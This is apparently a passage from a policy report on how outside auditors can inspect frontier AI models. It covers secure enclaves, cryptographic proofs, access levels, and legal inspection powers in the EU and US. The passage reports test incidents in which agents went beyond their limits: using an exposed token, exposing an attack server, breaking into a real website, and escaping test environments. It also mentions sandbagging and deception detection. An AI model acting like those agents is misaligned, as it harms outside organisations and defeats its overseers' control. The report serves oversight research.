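With embedded assessors, the weights stay on the developer's systems, but the developer may be able to watch the tests, which the auditor needs to keep secret. A secure enclave can protect both the weights and the tests. It is a sealed part of a computer where the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the tests, and neither sees what the other sent.

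### How a sealed test works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for such tests, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a similar one. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 secret prompts and wants to know whether a model's activations show signs of deception when it reports on its own work. Combining the two designs, the test would run roughly like this:

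1. The developer runs the weights through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and gives the auditor the string. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer has now committed itself to one exact model.
2. The developer supplies a mock model with the same controls but invented weights, which the auditor uses to write and debug the test code.
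3. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is a hardware attestation. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The weights and the prompts travel to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave hashes the weights, so the parties can check them against the commitment, and runs the test.
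6. The enclave releases only the agreed results, in this case 2,000 scores, with a signed statement that ties them to the hashes of the model and the test. It then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The signature is hard to forge because the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching keys. But a hash only identifies software that somebody already knows, so the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has to rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hash.

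The code review is awkward because the code that runs a model can be as secret as the weights. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A model consists largely of standard mathematical operations, so a developer can hide how its model combines them while the auditor still knows that none of them opens a network connection.

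The developer has to be equally careful with a white-box auditor's code, because a program that is supposed to return deception scores could return pieces of the weights disguised as scores.

### Trials and their costs

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Neither side risked confidential material, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

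Schnabl and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts for each. Their enclave could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Running it in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from the lack of a GPU.

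Newer enclaves include GPUs and avoid most of this penalty. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that an enclave added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model on long inputs.

An enclave slows white-box tests more than it slows ordinary use. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran white-box tests in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a slowdown of 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave. A GPU normally replays a recording of the model's instructions with little help from the main processor. The white-box tool switches the recording off because it has to copy out activations as each layer runs. The GPU and main processor then exchange many more messages, and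 the enclave encrypts each one.

Those percentages compare white-box tests inside an enclave with the same tests outside one, so they leave out the time the tool itself adds. In one set of timings, an ordinary run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds and a white-box run inside one took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. A developer could tolerate that delay for an audit. A more serious limit is that Pour Demain's design apparently doesn't cover fine-tuning, which did the most to expose hidden abilities in the sandbagging game described earlier. The design does cover reading and altering activations, tracing which parts of the model handled an input, and computing gradients.

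In 2026, Google let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the first test where both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. Both tests were black-box, so the enclave kept the evaluators' prompts secret but did not let them examine the model's internals.

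No trial has yet combined a secret frontier model with white-box tools. The Gemini test ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such GPUs. *vLLM-Lens*, the paper on the tool Pour Demain used, reports a run on a trillion-parameter model that took under five minutes on four machines, apparently without enclaves. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone. A further problem with these multi-machine enclaves, already raised in the 2024 pilot, is that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model.

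Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Standard terms would help. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards.

### Whom the auditor still has to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. In the Gemini trial, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider. Its services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. Some of Google's model code was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could neither inspect all of it nor check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. The arrangement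 still guards well against test questions slipping into training data by accident, but an auditor who suspected Google of deliberate cheating would want to use a different company's cloud.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also defeat sound hardware. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security review of that system found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity.

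Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose whose attestation to trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the weights at greater risk, since breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. A developer could answer an auditor's prompt on its own computers and prove that the answer came from the weights it had committed to. But the developer would normally have to see the prompt to answer it, so the auditor's test would no longer be secret.

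These proofs are also very slow for large models. Schnabl and colleagues describe one system for proving a model's answers as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave approach. If a proof made a test 1,000 times slower, an hour of testing would take about six weeks. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs still needed to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

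An auditor could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the developer commits to 10,000 answers and the auditor then picks 100 at random for proof. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the chance of missing all the fakes would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. But if it had faked only one, the auditor would have a 1% chance of catching it. Spot checks therefore suit claims about averages better than claims that something never happened.

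### What a limit on output protects

Enclaves and ordinary servers can both restrict how much data leaves them. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and a limit of one gigabyte a day:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days

If outgoing data were limited to one gigabyte a day, copying a model of about one terabyte would take almost three years, by which time it would probably be obsolete. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 are larger, at 1.4 terabytes according to Forkast, and would take 1,400 days to copy. A thief who accepted a less precise copy, stored at half a byte per parameter, could halve the time. The limit has to cover every route out of the machine, including backups and engineers' accounts.

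The same limit restricts a white-box auditor. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, its activations for a 5,000-token transcript fill 100 megabytes, and the auditor could export the activations for only ten such transcripts a day. The auditor would do better to analyse the activations inside the enclave and export the scores. The developer could then set a much lower limit.

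However, a limit on bytes does not prevent a competitor from using a model's answers to train another model to copy its behaviour, because a gigabyte of plain text holds more than 200 million tokens. The developer would also need to limit the number of queries or the length of the answers.

The limit doesn't protect a training method either. A page of text takes up about three kilobytes, so more than 300,000 pages would fit into one day's allowance, and an auditor who has read a page can remember it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas its methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts in the study warned that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

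| Secret | What technology can do | What depends on legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep them sealed and make copying very slow | Little, if the hardware and the reviewed code are sound |
| The auditor's tests | Hide them from the developer during the run | What graders and other staff do with them afterwards |
| Design of the model | Hide parts of the code | What auditors infer from activations and timing |
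| Training methods and red-team findings | Restrict who reads them and record the access | Everything a reader remembers |

A training method would be easier to protect if nobody had to read it. A program inside an enclave might search the training code and report only whether the scoring process could see the chain of thought, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. But the auditor would have to know the right question in advance and trust the program to recognise the answer, which is difficult with unfamiliar code. For open-ended investigation, a person still has to read the records, and the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law.

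### Rooms, laptops and rate limits

Auditors can do much of this reading without cryptography. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including on-site document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts that close automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened. A document room suits training records well because it lets the auditor read everything without taking the files away.

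Monitored laptops, which the developer supplies and controls, make copying harder and leave evidence of attempts. They may also show the developer which records interest the auditor. An independent administrator could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

Rate limits slow down anyone trying to imitate a model using its outputs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists time-bounded and rate-limited access among the options for sensitive information. But a low limit can make an audit too slow to find rare behaviours. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs, which takes a month at 1,000 a day.

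With Google's support, the British defence think tank RUSI convened a taskforce of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists to match protective measures to risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), distinguishes seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after an audit should have ended. The report rates these risks for six types of access and assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

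The framework is useful because it allows for risks in black-box access and for safer forms of white-box access. Ordinary queries can help someone imitate a model, and a forgotten account is a risk at any level of access. Hurel and colleagues note that after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody published the full weights on a file-sharing network. An enclave could have let those researchers run their tests without receiving the weights.

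However, Hurel and colleagues consider only risks that people cause or amplify, and mostly leave out what a misbehaving model might do during a test. Within three months, two evaluators had shown why an access agreement should cover that risk.

### When the auditor's test escapes

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026).

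OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it opened a server containing attack code to the public internet, though the attack did not work. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

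Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

Both evaluators specialise in this work, so competence alone is not enough protection. Outside testers often need a model with weakened safeguards to measure what it can do, and such a model is more dangerous if the test environment fails. An access agreement should therefore bind the auditor as well as the developer. OpenAI said it would review how it sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. On October 1, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

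An enclave without a network connection would suit many alignment tests, and attestation could let the developer check the network settings before sending the weights. For tests that need the live internet, the auditor could provide copies of the necessary tools on a closed network, though the tests would be somewhat less realistic.

### Which model and which records

An attestation can prove that the model with a given hash took the test, but not, by itself, that customers or the developer's own engineers use that model. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues designed a further step in which the service that answers users also runs in an enclave. The enclave does not start if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and it attaches a signed statement to each reply. Anthropic has published design principles for serving models from enclaves, so the idea is plausible, but no trial has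 linked a commercial frontier service to an audit in this way.

Even if the hash matches, the deployed system could differ from the audited one unless the commitment also covers the instructions, tools and filters around the model. Developers may also serve a compressed version to save money. Schnabl and colleagues can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but that does not prove that the two behave alike. A developer could still run another model internally, outside the attested service.

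MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking a data centre from outside its chips, using devices on the network cables to capture evidence of what the computers did. Powerful machines that nobody has to trust would repeat some of the work, and separate, much simpler secured devices would check whether the results matched. This could reveal an undeclared model, but inspectors would have to control physical access to the site, which is far more access than any developer has granted an alignment auditor.

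Cryptography also cannot show that a developer has supplied all its records. A hash can show whether a file has changed, but not whether other files exist. Developers could hash their training logs every day and give the hashes to an outsider, which would expose later changes and deletions. The auditor would still need independent records to compare with the logs. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, used agents' messages to discover that most of the transcripts were missing. If nobody logged a training run, the best evidence might be a bill for computing time or an engineer's memory of the run.

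## Legal powers to inspect AI developers

Every outside assessor described so far needed the developer's permission to examine its models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission order developers to open their general-purpose models for inspection and fine those that refuse. No American law written for AI gives outsiders a comparable right, though a bill in Congress would create one.

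| Law | Who can demand access | To what | Protection for secrets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, models, source code and weights | Officials and experts have a legal duty of secrecy | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No outside auditor; developers report to the state | Safety reports only | Incident reports are exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
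| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | No outside auditor; developers report to the state | Safety reports only | Developers may redact what they publish | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | Security and confidentiality rules that the developer sets | $1 million per violation per day |

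### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to check whether they comply. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing such a request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. Article 92 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations and can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

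The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. It lists weights, source code, the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during an interaction. Access may include everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission therefore has the legal power to demand the employee-like access that Transluce did not get at OpenAI.

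The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. An evaluator could then run secret prompts on the developer's servers without a secure enclave, but would have to trust that the logging was off.

These powers suit some alignment questions better than others. An expert with access to the weights could fine-tune a model suspected of hiding its abilities. But to find out whether training had rewarded the model for concealing its reasoning, the Commission would probably have to request the training records under Article 91 and would need to know what to ask for. Neither article provides for private interviews with engineers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has opened a secure whistleblower channel for people who work with developers,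 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the channel helps only if an employee decides to use it.

### Secrecy and fines under the AI Act

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The July regulation applies these duties to appointed experts, and requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. A developer can object that an expert is not independent, but the Commission rules on the objection.

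When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it considers shared owners, managers and staff, and any contract with the developer or one of its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule could therefore count against some of the people who know frontier models best, although it does not automatically exclude them. The Commission can instead appoint members of the scientific panel, most of whom work in academia.

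A developer facing a fine may see the evidence against it, which could include other companies' secrets. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. If any of them joins the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it, they must promptly tell the Commission. They will still know any training methods they read about, but the Commission can use the notice to look for the source if one leaks. The American rules for private accountants who audit defence contractors, described earlier, do not require such notice.

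The public may learn much less. The Commission must not disclose business secrets that it obtains in these proceedings, so it could base a decision on evidence that only officials and the developer's advisers have read.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion could therefore pay about €1.1 billion, roughly six times the maximum it could pay in daily penalties under DORA. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

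### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do this. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission.

The Code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. After a release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought where available, and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

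This is better than an ordinary customer account because the evaluator can read the model's reasoning and test the model without the filters. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and the second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

### The first four months of enforcement

As its first regulatory step, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, August 26, 2026). On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

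By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

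On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. So it had not yet used its power to examine either company's models, at least in this case.

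### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market but exempts research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

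An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

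Scannell's reading fits the text better for unreleased models, and an unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption is a weaker defence for them if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe. People familiar with the Commission's plans also suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether the companies had properly assessed the risks, without having to show that they had put the escaped agents into service.

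This dispute matters for alignment audits because much of their evidence comes from before a model's release. If the exemption covers internal models completely, the Commission could not make a developer show whether such a model sabotages its engineers' work. Even under the official's broader reading, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped and caused harm. A voluntary assessor such as METR can look at internal models before anything has gone wrong.

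### California and New York

American state law relies on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

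Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not require a report under this definition. The agents attacked another company, but nobody was hurt. The definition was probably meant to spare developers from reporting every odd test result, but it left out an incident serious enough that OpenAI let outsiders investigate it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither state gives an outside auditor the right to examine a model or its training records. An auditor may be able to use the reports to decide which questions to ask, but the developer can still refuse to answer them.

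On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Falsely claiming that a model is aligned might count as deception, but the FTC would first need evidence that the claim was false.

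### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would create two kinds of outside inspection. One is an annual audit of whether a large frontier developer follows its own published safety framework. The audit requirement would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would have access to all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result.

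The developer could protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. Some defence contractors imposed similar conditions on government auditors who read their internal audits. These conditions may suit an audit of written procedures, but they would hamper an alignment auditor who needs to compare thousands of transcripts.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. This verifier would judge whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows them. It would report at least every six months. It would also cover models that only the company's own staff use, which would avoid the main gap in the European law.

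The verifier would have several rights that OpenAI's embedded assessors lack:

- **Access on request.** The developer would have to provide unredacted material promptly or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Its security rules would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.
- **Disclosure of limits.** The verifier would have to describe any material restriction on its access in its report.
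- **A direct route to the government.** The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.
- **Review of redactions.** Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge an excessive cut in the public report. An official could then read the full version and decide.

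Under these terms, Apollo Research could have taken its access dispute with OpenAI to a public authority. Competitors also could not use freedom of information requests to obtain the reports and supporting material that verifiers give the government, because the bill exempts both from such requests.

The bill still lets the developer choose its verifier. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems, which should discourage lenient reports, but a developer could still look for the least demanding firm. Verifiers would also have near-total immunity from lawsuits, which may attract more firms to the work but removes one reason for them to be careful.

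Its subject, catastrophic risk, is also narrower than alignment. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that evade their developers' control, but a model that often lies about its programming work might fall outside the verifier's remit unless somebody could connect the lies to such a catastrophe.

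The bill's definition of a reportable incident is broader than California's because a loss of control counts even if nobody is injured. The Hugging Face breach might therefore have qualified, but the bill does not define "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different proposal, warns that such terms can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

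The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing, those models could fall below the threshold and not be subject to inspection.

### Support for the bill and its prospects

The bill's three Republican and three Democratic sponsors argue that it would give developers a single national standard and spare smaller companies, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs the bill. Private organisations would do most of the inspecting, which fits OpenAI's argument that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models.

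According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the main obstacle appears to be the White House, which prefers that the industry police itself. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models "have every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

States may also object to the bill because it would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this provision targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If federal verification proved weak, a state could not require stronger verification.

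The House received the bill on July 23 and referred it to two committees. It had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Later that month, Curi found a consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon.

### A standards body run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their records and punishes those who break the rules.

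An industry body could pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could set one standard for access and redaction. Its test results would also be easier to compare than those of several evaluators working under different contracts. But FINRA, the industry body for US brokers, has power over them because federal law generally requires them to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker who refuses to hand over records can lose the right to work in the industry. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer could leave to avoid an unwelcome inspection.

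The body would also need rules to stop its members from learning one another's secrets. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals may have the skill and motive to find faults, but they are the companies that developers least want to let in. They could run black-box tests fairly safely, but access to training records would give them the information that trade secret law protects.

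Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen wants measurement standards, channels for telling outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix the faults. An industry body could provide the standards and channels quite easily, but it would need some power over its members to enforce the duty.

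### Government testing centres

Government testers could avoid the commercial pressures on private evaluators, but they are exposed to political pressure. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

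That reporting line is not evidence that anyone has altered a test result. But a White House that wants American companies to move quickly may not welcome a report that delays a popular model, and it could use a harsh report against a company it dislikes. Developers would have more reason to withhold secrets if they suspected that either motive influenced the centre's reports. The FRONTIER Act would not remove this concern, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers.

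Capacity is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to make the American centre test every frontier model before release. The centre could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would have had little effect unless the centre had enough staff and tools to test every new model on time.

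The UK AI Security Institute has more technical experience than most evaluators and helped run the sandbagging experiment described earlier. But it has no statutory right to demand access to a model either, and relies on agreements with developers.

### Statutory access compared with voluntary agreements

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they have given auditors deeper access sooner. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach within weeks of the attack, and the investigators read raw chains of thought from an unreleased model. The Commission was still assessing written replies in December. By then, METR had examined internal models at four companies and published its conclusions, some of them harsh.

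Voluntary terms can also change quickly. OpenAI issued its second and third invitations within weeks, after the investigators explained what was missing. A legislature could hardly have amended SB 53's definition of an incident in that time. Developers may also be more candid with a small evaluator than with an authority that can fine them.

The argument for a legal right to inspect is that developers may not want to cooperate. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that companies' current disclosures are "only based on their goodwill". In its dispute with OpenAI, Apollo could complain publicly about its access but could not compel OpenAI to widen it. The AI Office could at least follow up with a binding request when it found the voluntary documents insufficient. A law also applies to companies that have never invited an auditor.

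Some evaluators' ties to the industry strengthen this case. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to a member of the OpenAI foundation's board, who joined after the investigation ended, according to METR. In such a small field, outsiders would find it easier to trust an auditor chosen and supervised by a public authority than one invited by the developer.

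It is too early to tell from Europe whether legal powers will produce better audits, and the companies may still defeat the first investigations by relying on the research exemption. But developers have already given auditors access to very sensitive material voluntarily, and then limited what they could examine or publish. A law would therefore add most if it let auditors appeal such limits to someone outside the company. The FRONTIER Act would allow appeals over both access and redactions. The AI Act allows them only for evaluators whom the Commission appoints, so METR, Apollo and Transluce gain no right of appeal when they work under their own agreements.

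## Which access each alignment claim needs

An auditor with a contractual or statutory right to inspect still has to decide what to ask for. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and Charnock and colleagues proposed grading the access that evaluators receive. Neither group wrote specifically about alignment.

### Four levels of assurance

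Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the material available at the level below it.

| Level | Time | Material | What the auditor can and cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its chain of thought; the option to switch off safety filters; written statements from the company | Glaring problems, but not deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
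| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; some training data; past incidents; interviews across several departments | Negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, but not collusion or compromised monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
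| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the computing hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but not entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the developer's statements. For example, an auditor may want to know whether training penalised a model for certain kinds of reasoning. At AAL-1, the developer answers in writing. At AAL-2, the auditor reads samples of the training logs, repeats some of the developer's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one in use. At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate using any log, dataset or interview. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties, and inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

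Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They want auditors to count a refusal of access against the developer if it lacks adequate justification, as the Pentagon's auditors sometimes did with contractors. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially.

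They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. OpenAI's embedded assessments come fairly close to AAL-2 in the kinds of records they cover. However, an AAL-2 auditor assumes the samples are representative, which is doubtful if the developer picks them, as OpenAI did at first for the Hugging Face investigators.

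### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator has to use both. They combine the first two into three access levels:

- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information, such as yes-or-no statements about the developer's own tests. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** gives grey-box access and substantial information, including the methods and sample sizes of internal tests. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
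- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal test reports, red-teaming transcripts and controlled searches of the training data. It might suit a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluator's results.

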